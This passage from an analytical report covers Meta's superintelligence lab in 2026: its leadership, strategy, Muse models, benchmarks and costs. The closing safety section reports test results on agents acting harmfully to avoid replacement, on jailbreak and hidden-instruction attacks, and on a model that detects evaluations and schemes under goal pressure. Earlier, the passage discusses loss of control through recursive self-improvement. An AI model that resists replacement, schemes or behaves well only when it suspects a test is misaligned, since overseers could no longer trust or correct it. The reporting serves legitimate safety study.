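In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, around a tenth of its workforce, while its spending on AI was rising. The cuts went far beyond MSL, so they are weak evidence of how well Wang was running it.

Meta was also trying to reorganise its other work around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Emily Dalton Smith, the head of product for this "AI for Work" programme, left in June, only months after her appointment, according to The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026), citing an internal memo seen by Reuters. In *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, Shanklin (2026) reported in August that Meta had dropped a plan to cut thousands more jobs, because the AI was not good enough to support it. Dropping the plan was probably better than carrying it out, but Meta seems to have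 been far into planning the layoffs before it found out whether the technology could do the work.

### Who runs the division now

As of December 2026, Wang still runs the division and reports to Zuckerberg. In November he spoke publicly as Meta's chief AI officer. The four groups also appear to remain in place, although Meta has since created a separate unit to sell AI to businesses.

Meta does not publish an organisation chart, so the present roles of Friedman, Zhao and Fergus are harder to confirm. In January 2026, Zuckerberg gave Daniel Gross, whom Meta had hired with Friedman, a new job planning computing capacity for Meta Compute, a company-wide initiative. LeCun's departure is the clearest among the founding leaders.

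It is also hard to know how many of the eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo are still at Meta. Neither Knight nor Andrew Tulloch, the best-known person to leave TBD Lab since, was among them. Tulloch had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab and reportedly turned down a $1.5 billion offer from Zuckerberg in the summer of 2025. He joined Meta that autumn and was leaving by September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until the company had launched the Muse agent. His reasons were unclear. He was useful to Meta because he stayed for about a year and saw a launch through, though probably less useful than it had hoped when it made the offer.

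Longer-serving staff have also left. Rohit Patel, a director at MSL, left in October after eight years at Meta to found Ndoc, a small AI company, according to Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*.

Meta can still recruit from its competitors. In August 2026 Luke Metz joined from OpenAI, reporting to Wang, as Fried (2026) confirmed in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned earlier in 2026, so Meta was his third employer in about a year. When researchers move this often, a departure from MSL is weaker evidence of trouble than a departure would be in most industries.

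### Was the upheaval necessary?

Analysts disagreed about the reorganisations from the start. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that frequent changes of direction come "with the territory" in a technology race. Glover pointed out that most of Meta's main competitors had been far more stable. The August reorganisation was Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months by The Information's count, although at least one came before Wang arrived.

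The release dates give some support to the view that this was the downside of rebuilding quickly. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Muse Wonder, the first that Meta calls frontier-class, followed in October. By Meta's description, the lab reached the frontier only a few months later than Zuckerberg had hoped. That is quick for a group that barely existed in June 2025, and much better than the previous organisation managed with Behemoth.

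But this is mostly evidence in favour of TBD Lab. Zuckerberg could have created a small, well-paid lab and given it plenty of computers without reorganising thousands of other people twice in one summer. In April he had received Wang's advice about starting from scratch, yet in June he was still telling staff how excited he was about Llama 4.1 and 4.2. He may have wanted to keep the Llama team together until the new researchers arrived, or he may not yet have decided. Either way, Meta broke up the team seven weeks after signalling that its work would continue, which looks like poor management even if the new models are good.

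Resentment seems to have lasted as well. *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (Globes, October 2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile, credits Wang with bringing Meta back into the AI race but adds that he angered employees in the process. An unhappy workforce can still produce good models, at least for a while. The greater risk is probably to FAIR, where the benefits of research can take years to appear, so Meta might not notice for some time that it had lost them.

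## Is the lab meant to compete with the leading labs or to serve Meta's own products?

TBD Lab kept hiring while Wang cut jobs in the rest of the division, so training new models clearly comes first at MSL. It is less clear what Meta wants the models for. It may want people and companies to choose them over models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Or it may want them mainly to keep people on Facebook and Instagram longer and sell more advertising, in which case they only need to be good enough for that.

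Zuckerberg has said the lab is meant both to compete with the leading labs and to serve Meta's own products, and Meta's actions mostly support this. But the emphasis has changed. In 2025 he described superintelligence as something for individuals to use in their own lives. By the summer of 2026 Meta was also selling a model to developers and preparing to sell tools to large companies, neither of which an advertising business needs to do.

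### Personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg set out his aim in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Zuckerberg wrote that it was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He used "personal superintelligence" to mean a version that each person would direct. It would know its user deeply and help with whatever they wanted, from creating something to being a better friend.

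Zuckerberg contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to "live on a dole of its output". This was hardly fair to OpenAI, whose best-known product was already an assistant for individuals. He also predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", and that glasses that see and hear what the wearer does would become their main computers. Both changes would suit Meta well, since it runs the world's largest social networks and sells such glasses.

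Goldman noticed the fit at the time and described the lab as an extension of Meta's "product machine". The analysts she interviewed that August disagreed with each other. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, liked Meta's prospects because it depended less on research than its competitors did and was using AI to add daily users, and therefore revenue. Mike Proulx of Forrester was certain that Meta was trying to build "the best and most powerful AI models, period". He pointed out that Zuckerberg had recently described glasses, not the social apps, as the main way superintelligence would enter people's lives.

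Newman and Proulx could both be right, because Newman was explaining why Meta could do well even if its lab did not, and Proulx was describing what Zuckerberg wanted.

That October, Zuckerberg put the ambition more directly in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), telling investors he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab". He also argued that they should not worry about the cost. Some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in seven or more, so Meta would build computing capacity early in case the optimists were right. If they were wrong, Meta would use the extra capacity for its existing business, and at worst it would build more slowly for a while.

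Because of this fallback, Meta would buy the computers either way, so its spending is little help in judging which aim matters more. Zuckerberg's state of mind when he approved the spending is a little more revealing. In *Muse Wonder*, an October 2026 interview with the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), he recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models, and asking Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" He would have had less reason to ask if he had thought of the computers mainly as equipment for ranking ads. But he told this story after the models had turned out well, so it is weak evidence.

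### What language models do for the feed and the ads

Meta had many uses for AI before it set up its superintelligence lab. On the October call, Zuckerberg described the company as "three giant transformers" that choose what people see on Facebook, on Instagram and in ads. Transformers are the type of neural network also used in language models, but these three learn mainly from what people watch, skip, click and buy.

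When someone opens Instagram, a fast system picks a manageable number of candidates from an enormous stock of ads. A slower, more accurate model then estimates how likely the person is to respond to each one, and an auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids. If one advertiser offers $20 for a sale and the model gives its ad a 1% chance of producing one, showing that ad is worth 20 cents on average. A $10 offer with a 3% chance is worth 30 cents, so the lower bidder should win. If the estimates are wrong, Meta shows the wrong ad and earns less, and the advertiser misses a customer. Ordinary posts go through similar steps without the bids.

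A system that learns only from behaviour has trouble with a new post because nobody has reacted to it yet, but a language model can analyse the post itself. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the finance chief, said that a language model now analyses every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels (its short videos) for features such as topic and tone. Meta can use these labels for ranking, recommendations and enforcing its content rules. It also has language-model agents that assess the quality of posts, detect trends and test changes to the ranking system.

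Meta has gone further with ads. In the second quarter of 2026 it introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, which uses a language model to predict the best match from the ads and the person's preferences together. Earlier systems scored every possible ad separately. Meta has put the first such model into the retrieval step.

Li gave three figures for recent improvements in advertising. A conversion is an action the advertiser wanted, such as a purchase.

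| Gain | What increased | What Meta credited |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | Ad clicks on Facebook | Better models of users' interests, combined with GEM and sequence learning |
| 15.7% | Conversions on Facebook | The same combination |
| 1% | Conversions for app events on Instagram | Early pilots that used language models to understand users' preferences |

GEM is Meta's large ad-ranking model, and sequence learning means learning from the order of a person's past actions. Li credited only the 1% gain to language models, so the two larger gains are not early results of MSL's language models. They are still impressive. If both have the same baseline, conversions per click rose by about 7% (1.157 ÷ 1.083 = 1.068), so the system was finding people more likely to become customers as well as attracting more clicks. Li did not give the baseline, and companies naturally choose their best results for investor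 calls.

Meta's apps earned $59.4 billion from ads that quarter. If the pilot's 1% gain extended to all of them and revenue rose by the same percentage, Meta would earn about $590 million more per quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. The apps' other revenue, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions, had only just reached $1 billion a quarter. So a small improvement in advertising can be worth more than a new product with millions of users.

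This gives Meta a strong reason to be good at language models, but a much weaker one to be at the frontier. Recognising that a video is about baking bread does not require one of the world's best models, and since Meta has to process every public post, it would probably prefer a small model that is cheap to run. Li also told investors that Meta had only begun using Muse models to analyse content that quarter, so most of the labelling work must have started with other models.

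Meta's longer-term research could change this. The company is developing recommendation systems built around language models from the start, and has trained a large model continuously on recommendation data. Li reported "healthy scaling laws", meaning that the model improved predictably as Meta made it larger or trained it on more data. If that continues, people who know how to train frontier models would be valuable to the ads business even if it never used Muse. For now, Li separates the two aims fairly clearly. She expected Meta's reach to let it offer useful AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", whereas being at the frontier would open new markets.

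### The plan of July 2026

Zuckerberg described those markets on the same call, on 29 July 2026. He divided Meta's opportunity into three parts:

- **The core business.** Meta would use AI to improve recommendations and ads, and to help its staff develop products faster. It would also fill its apps with more AI-generated pictures and videos.
- **Personal agents.** These would work around the clock on a person's health, finances, relationships or other goals. Meta launched the Muse agent soon afterwards.
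- **Sales to businesses.** Meta would sell access to its models through an API, agents that talk to a company's customers, and coding and productivity tools. It might also rent out computers.

Meta's core business has the least need for frontier models. Personal agents need them more, because an agent that manages someone's money has to get many steps right in a row, and people will notice its mistakes much sooner than a slightly worse choice of video. Such agents also suit Meta, which is good at making simple products for enormous numbers of people. If Zuckerberg is right that billions of people will have them, serving Meta's own users and competing with the leading labs will be much the same task.

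Sales to businesses are the clearest sign that Meta wants to compete with the leading labs. Agents that answer customers' questions on WhatsApp are a natural extension of advertising, since Meta already deals with millions of advertisers and plans to charge them for results. Coding tools and an API don't build on the advertising business in this way, and Zuckerberg admitted that selling them would take "a somewhat different muscle than we have historically had". He was planning to sell productivity tools, although a year earlier he had predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software.

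Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Zuckerberg which of these opportunities would produce a measurable return first. Zuckerberg replied that a substantial amount of Meta's computing went towards training models "to be a leading lab", and that the rest went to products and sources of revenue. He did not choose among the products, but he treated being a leading lab as worth funding in its own right, before any particular product.

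Serving Meta's own products might also require very good models because Meta uses AI in its own work. Li listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main causes of a 55% rise in expenses, so Meta was paying other companies a significant amount to use their AI. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was developing coding and productivity tools partly because it needed them itself. He had made a similar case for Llama in 2024, when he wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model. If Meta's engineers need the best available model and Meta does not want to buy it from OpenAI or Anthropic, it has to train its own, even if it never sells access.

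### The case for sticking to advertising

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Meta should not try to compete with the leading labs. Shortly before the July call, he wrote *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, the speech he wished Zuckerberg would give. In it, Thompson's Zuckerberg admits that he has spent years trying to own a platform that other companies build on, first on mobile phones and then in virtual reality, and has never properly appreciated his advertising business.

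Thompson wanted Meta to spend heavily on AI. He thought AI threatened every purely digital company, and that depending on someone else's models was risky. He also expected AI to improve recommendations and targeting, and to let Meta turn far more of what people see into advertising. But he wanted Meta to leave work and productivity to OpenAI and Anthropic, and to focus on entertaining people and selling them things outside work. He considered not selling AI to businesses one of Meta's biggest advantages.

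He also proposed a way to hold Zuckerberg to this. Meta would rent out some of its computers for short terms and keep the right to take them back. The rent would serve as a hurdle rate, the minimum that any internal project must earn. If an outside customer would pay $5 million a month for a group of machines, Meta should reclaim them only for something worth more than that.

Ad ranking could often pass this test, because Meta can try a new model on some of its users and measure the extra revenue within weeks. Training a frontier model would almost always fail it at first, because the model earns nothing during training and nobody knows how good it will be. The rule would therefore probably exclude most of what TBD Lab does, even though it looks neutral. Some people would welcome that, given how much money Zuckerberg has lost on virtual reality, but the rule would also exclude good investments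 that take years to pay off.

On the real call, Zuckerberg accepted a small part of this advice. Meta was considering renting out computers, and customers had offered well above what it had paid for them. But he thought it would be "foolish" to sell all the capacity for a short-term profit, because selling intelligence would bring higher margins than selling the computers it runs on. He also announced the business products that Thompson had wanted him to avoid.

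Thompson's argument about focus is persuasive because Meta has little experience of selling software to companies. But his point that Meta should not depend on other companies' models weakens his argument, since Meta would then have to pay to train good models anyway, and offering them to outsiders would add comparatively little cost. Serving outside customers would still take up computers that could be ranking ads, and computers were scarce in 2026.

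### From open weights to closed, and partly back

Meta's choices about publishing model weights help show what the lab is for, because a company that only wants better ads loses little by giving its models away. Zuckerberg made that argument for releasing Llama in 2024, when Meta was not selling access to it.

Zuckerberg began to qualify his support for open-source AI in the personal superintelligence letter. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In October 2025 he still told investors that Meta's approach was to advance open-source AI. But when MSL released Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private, and by July Meta was selling access to the updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, through a new public API.

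So the argument of 2024 no longer applied, and Meta now had the same reason as OpenAI to keep its weights private. Safety may also have been part of the decision, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much. But the commercial reason would have been enough, and it makes sense only if Meta expects customers to choose its models over others. Selling access was probably not the only commercial reason, because a closed model also stops competitors from putting Meta's work into their own assistants. That would matter even to a company that cared only about its apps.

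In October 2026 Meta partly returned to open releases with Muse Spark Open. This is not much evidence that it has given up competing, since Google and OpenAI also publish some models while selling access to their best. This approach gives up little revenue, and developers who get used to the free model may later pay for the better one. It also puts pressure on competitors that make their money from cheaper models. Publishing its best model as soon as it was ready would suggest different priorities, because Meta would be giving away the model it most wanted to sell.

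Zuckerberg gives a more idealistic account in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), which argues that safety depends on a balance of power and that restricting superintelligence to a few institutions would be dangerous. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. Open weights do spread power, since anyone with enough computers can run and change the model without Meta's permission. Cheap access through an app spreads the benefits but leaves Meta in control of the model, its price and its rules. Most of Meta's users will only ever have app access, so the essay's argument fits Muse Spark Open better than the Muse agent.

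Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, supported open-source AI but thought the argument self-serving. According to Fortune (2026), he objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed, even fully open ones. This goes too far, because people who can run a model for free also benefit from it. But they would still depend on Meta for the next version, and Meta has already shown that it might not publish one.

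Zuckerberg also defended distillation, even from another company's models, as Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing. He thought it important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This position helps a lab that is behind, because it can learn from better models, and hurts the leading lab most. Meta was still catching up in August 2026. The principle would be better tested if Meta took the lead and competitors began to distil Muse.

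### Wang's warning about superintelligence

On 22 November 2026, Wang published a post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, and Wang thought the proof far surpassed any human achievement in intellectual power. He expected AI to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, according to *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Sunil, 2026).

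His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems with less human input each time. He said it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He found it equally hard to imagine controlling a system 1,000 times smarter and more capable than people in every field. He criticised "lazy thinking" in the industry that treats this outcome as inevitable.

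Wang's line "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" drew the most attention, and Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) also highlighted it. He presumably put "handover" in quotation marks because he was rejecting an idea he had heard from others. He did not predict that humans would lose control. He thought a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

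This is a strange position for the man Zuckerberg hired to catch up with the leading labs. Wang could reasonably reply that Meta cannot change the default path by stopping alone, since the other labs would carry on, and that a company with a leading model has more influence over the rules. But every lab can make that argument, and if they all act on it, the race continues. Wang also thought the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable were "likely solved". If so, another well-funded competitor mostly makes the race faster, which is what he was worried about.

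Meta has also opposed some ways the industry might slow down together. Sunil reported that Zuckerberg rejected a call for a global slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. In his August essay, Zuckerberg had opposed any policy that delayed American model releases "even by a month", because foreign models could then race ahead. Neither position strictly contradicts Wang's post, which called for different behaviour without endorsing a pause, but they leave fewer ways to bring that behaviour about.

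Wang described Meta's alternative in a follow-up the same weekend. Zuckerberg had called for all labs, including Meta's, to spend "the vast majority of compute" on their users and customers, which would leave little for recursive self-improvement. His emphasis had changed considerably since July 2025, when he presented Meta's self-improving systems as good news.

The proposal limits a share of computing rather than an amount, so a company as large as Meta could still do a lot within the limit. Meta expected capital expenditure of at least $130 billion in 2026, and a tenth of that is $13 billion of data centres and computers, more than most labs could spend on everything. It is also hard to define what would count towards the limit. An engineer who asks an AI agent to fix some training code is probably doing ordinary work, but a thousand agents that design and run experiments on the next model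 are close to what Wang fears, and there is no obvious line between them. Outsiders would need access to a lab's internal records to check whether it was complying.

Meta could accept the limit more easily than most of its competitors. With 3.6 billion people using its apps every day, it can use almost any number of computers for recommendations, ads and assistants. A lab with fewer users would have to give up much more of its research to reach the same ratio. Wang and Zuckerberg may well believe that the rule would make AI safer, and it might. It would also let Meta keep training frontier models while its competitors gave up more of their research than it did.

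## How good are the models the new lab has produced?

MSL released nine Muse language models between April and November 2026. The strongest, Muse Wonder Full, came within two points of the top score on a leading independent ranking when it launched in October. That is much closer to the frontier than Llama 4 got. But a revised version of the ranking put it further behind two weeks later, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. Meta's models do best on long documents and legal work, and worse on health questions and some of the hardest programming. Meta has also made a small model, Muse Ember, that is unusually good for its price.

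### Nine models in seven months

The ranking is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on every major model. In the current version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. The firm replaces tests as models master them, so scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at the start of September, and the stronger Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped a science test that had become too easy and added two harder tests of office work.

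The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens of input and output. Some come from *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), published by the price tracker ModelIndex.ai.

| Released in 2026 | Model | What it added | Price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | First model from the new lab | Free in Meta AI |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Better use of tools; first public API | $1.25 / $4.25 |
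| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Better coding; launched with Muse Code, Meta's coding agent | |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Small open-weight model | $0.30 / $1.20 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Longer tasks, and several at once | $1.25 / $4.25 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Larger base model, better memory | $4 / $20 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | Meta's highest scores | Muse Code subscribers only |
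| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Downloadable version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Free for many developers |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | Low cost for repetitive work | $0.10 / $0.50 |

The first Muse Spark was a respectable start. It came fourth on the index with 52, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (both 57) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53), according to the technology blog llmx-tech. It led the other top models on a hard set of health questions and on interpreting charts. But it scored 59.0 against GPT-5.4's 75.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming through the command line. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the health training data. It also acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks for agents.

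Muse Spark 1.1 competed mainly on price. In *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the education company DeepLearning.AI judged it strong at using tools but roughly second-tier overall. Its token prices were well below the medians of $2.00 and $10.00 that Artificial Analysis gave for similar models. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had not compared Muse Spark 1.1 with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it trailed them on one public coding benchmark. Meta had also chosen its comparisons selectively for Llama 4. Its choice of comparisons was better in October, when it compared Muse Wonder Full with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, all recent models.

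With Muse Spark 1.3, Meta focused on making agents easier to work with. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta said it had trained the model to ask when a request was ambiguous, confirm before doing anything consequential, and say when it was stuck. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that the model came third on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. But that result used the model's "max" reasoning setting, which only Meta's partners could use until Meta finished more safety tests.

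At launch, Muse Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53, as Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. But Meta did not offer Wonder Full through its API, so companies that wanted to build it into their own software had to use the ordinary Muse Wonder instead.

### What "active" parameters are

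Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, or weights. Like Maverick, it uses only a small part of its network for each token, in this case 42 billion parameters (about 5%). These active parameters change from token to token, so a computer running the model has to keep all 816 billion in memory.

The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how fast it runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the example of two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. If each parameter takes up one byte, the whole model needs 816 gigabytes and just fits. Each computer can read 1,200 gigabytes from memory per second. Reading the 42 gigabytes of active parameters for each token would therefore limit the model to about 29 tokens a second.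 If the model used every parameter for every token, the limit would be about 1.5 tokens a second.

Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training, and it has the same base model as 1.3, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). So the model Meta released is one version behind its best Spark and well behind Wonder. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, which excludes Chinese models from the comparison. The best Chinese models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored only 32 on the index later that month.

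### Scaling in steps

After Behemoth, Meta had good reason to try new training methods on smaller models first. The new lab uses what it calls a "scaling ladder", in which a method has to work on each generation of models before Meta trains a larger one, as Fortune (2026) explained when Muse Spark came out.

Meta first trains a series of small models and fits a scaling law to the results. This is a formula for how prediction error falls as a lab spends more computation on training. A common form is:

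L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the model's error, C is the amount of computation, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the small models. They compare two training methods by how much computation each needs to reach the same error.

Meta reported that its new method needed less than a tenth of the computation that Llama 4 Maverick's did to reach the same capability. Improvements that look small can produce a saving that large. If α were 0.05, for example, reducing A by 11% would help about as much as using ten times the computation.

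However, the comparison is with Meta's own previous model, Maverick, which was disappointing. Meta also said Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. But closed labs don't usually publish their base models, so this is probably weak evidence of how it compares with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Meta ran a similar check on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. As Meta did more of it, Muse Spark improved steadily on both the training tasks and tasks it had not seen. This is useful because reinforcement learning often becomes unstable at large scale. If small runs predict large ones, Meta can identify a bad method without a large run. But a scaling law does not guarantee that people will like the finished model, or that the trend will continue at untested scales.

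### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A lab can raise its benchmark scores by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, a practice developers call "benchmaxxing". After Maverick, Meta had particular reason to show that it hadn't done this. In its launch post for Muse Wonder, it compared Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on two sets of tasks.

The horizontal axis of Meta's plot showed a combined score on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in post-training, and the vertical axis showed the average score on tasks it had not targeted. Each model had a point for each level of reasoning effort, meaning how much work it did before answering.

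As they reasoned for longer, both models improved on unfamiliar tasks at a similar rate. But Wonder Full did better on those tasks than the trend for Spark 1.3 would predict from its score on targeted tasks. To take invented numbers, if the trend predicts 50 on unfamiliar tasks for a model that scores 70 on targeted ones, Wonder Full would score 70 on targeted tasks and more than 50 on unfamiliar ones.

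Meta's explanation is that Wonder Full started from a larger and stronger base model (the network after pretraining). This is plausible, because pretraining data covers far more subjects than any set of post-training tasks, and a larger network can retain more of the rare facts and patterns in that data. Post-training can then teach a general habit, such as checking a document against a list of requirements, and the model has enough background to apply it to a lease as well as to the code it was trained on. A smaller model may learn the same habit but lack the background on leases to use it well.

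The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation, because the two models differed in their post-training as well as the size of their base, and Meta chose which tasks to count as unfamiliar. A cleaner test would use the same post-training on a small and a large base model. The plot also left out competitors' models, so it cannot show that Muse performs better on new tasks than Claude or GPT does.

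The new version of the Intelligence Index is a rough independent check, since it replaced several tests and bases 60% of the score on questions or answers that model developers cannot see. Opus 5.5 again scored 58, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57. Muse Wonder Full, which previously scored 56, must now score 50 or less, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50.

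Wonder Full fell far behind Opus 5.5 on the new tests, which suggests that Meta's models handle new tests less well than Anthropic's. Meta may have tuned its models to the older tests, perhaps unintentionally, or its models may be weaker at science and difficult coding, which the new tests include more of. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost ground, going from 3 points behind the leader to 12, so the problem was not unique to Meta.

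### What the models cost to use

Token price is a poor guide to the cost of a job, because some models use many more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the average cost per task on its index. The table gives the figures for each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
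| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

On these figures, Muse Wonder is hard to recommend for general use. GPT-6 Astra scored 13 points higher for slightly less money, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher for less than a fifth of the cost. A company might still choose Wonder for a task it does especially well, or run it at a lower reasoning setting, where it would cost less.

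Muse Ember is much better value. It scored 36, and no model that scored at least as high was cheaper, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Opus 5.5 on its lowest reasoning setting scored 35 and cost seven times as much.

Ember and Haiku have the same prices for input and output tokens, but Ember used about a third as many output tokens, and its price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed, is 60% lower than Haiku's. Cached input matters a great deal for agents because they usually resend the whole history of their work at every step. An agent that reads a 50,000-token file and then takes 100 steps will send about 5 million tokens of mostly repeated text. That would cost 50 cents at Ember's full input price of $0.10 per million tokens, but 2 cents at the cached price of $0.004.

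Meta had been working on shorter reasoning since the first Muse Spark, which it trained by rewarding correct answers and penalising long thinking. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then began to reason for longer again to solve harder ones. If Meta trained Ember in a similar way, that might explain why Ember uses so few tokens.

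Ember's main weakness is factual recall. It answered 21.1% of the questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, compared with 34.7% for Haiku and 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It declined to answer 64% of them, so it seldom made things up. This weakness hardly matters for an agent that extracts figures from invoices, since the facts are in the invoice, but it would matter more in a general chat assistant.

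Ember was also better at some kinds of programming than others. It beat Haiku by 40.9% to 32.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but lost by 27.2% to 34.9% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. Meta published both results in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), where it gave Haiku's Terminal-Bench score as 39.2%, higher than Artificial Analysis had measured.

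### What the safety tests found

Meta assesses each new model for three dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control. It rates the model without safeguards and then with them, and releases it only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower".

Without safeguards, the first Muse Spark reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. With these in place, the model refused 98.0% of requests on a biological weapons test, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta dated the report 28 April, almost three weeks after it released the model.

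By July, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of a standard set of hacking exercises, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). But it was far behind competitors on more realistic attacks, succeeding 0.5% of the time on one set, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

Muse Spark 1.1 was also much harder to misuse or mislead than the first version. Lower figures are better in all three of these tests:

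| What the test measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour by an agent under pressure, for example to avoid replacement | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Prompts designed to get round the model's rules | 25.2% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Attackers' instructions hidden in material an agent reads | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

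These are big improvements for three months' work, and Meta needed them before it let developers build agents on the model. But all three tests are public, and Muse Spark was unusually likely to detect when it was being tested.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found more of this "evaluation awareness" in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. The model often described scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it, sometimes naming Apollo. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. Apollo also looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. It found little in realistic settings, but much more when it gave the model a strong goal and conditions that favoured scheming.

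Meta then searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. Meta found them in 17.6% of cases on public tests but only 1.0% on its own unpublished ones. Muse Spark may have read about the public tests during training, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic.

The effect on behaviour seems to have been small. Meta found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, and in each the model did better when it voiced suspicion. One of the three checks whether a model refuses to guess when it lacks information. The model was right 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% when it didn't, but it voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of cases. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by about 2 percentage points (0.085 × 25 = 2.1).

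The calculation misses any suspicion that the model did not write down, as Meta acknowledged. The difference may also have another cause, since obvious trick questions are easier both to recognise as tests and to get right. The finding is a good reason to put more weight on unpublished tests, though it did not justify blocking the release.

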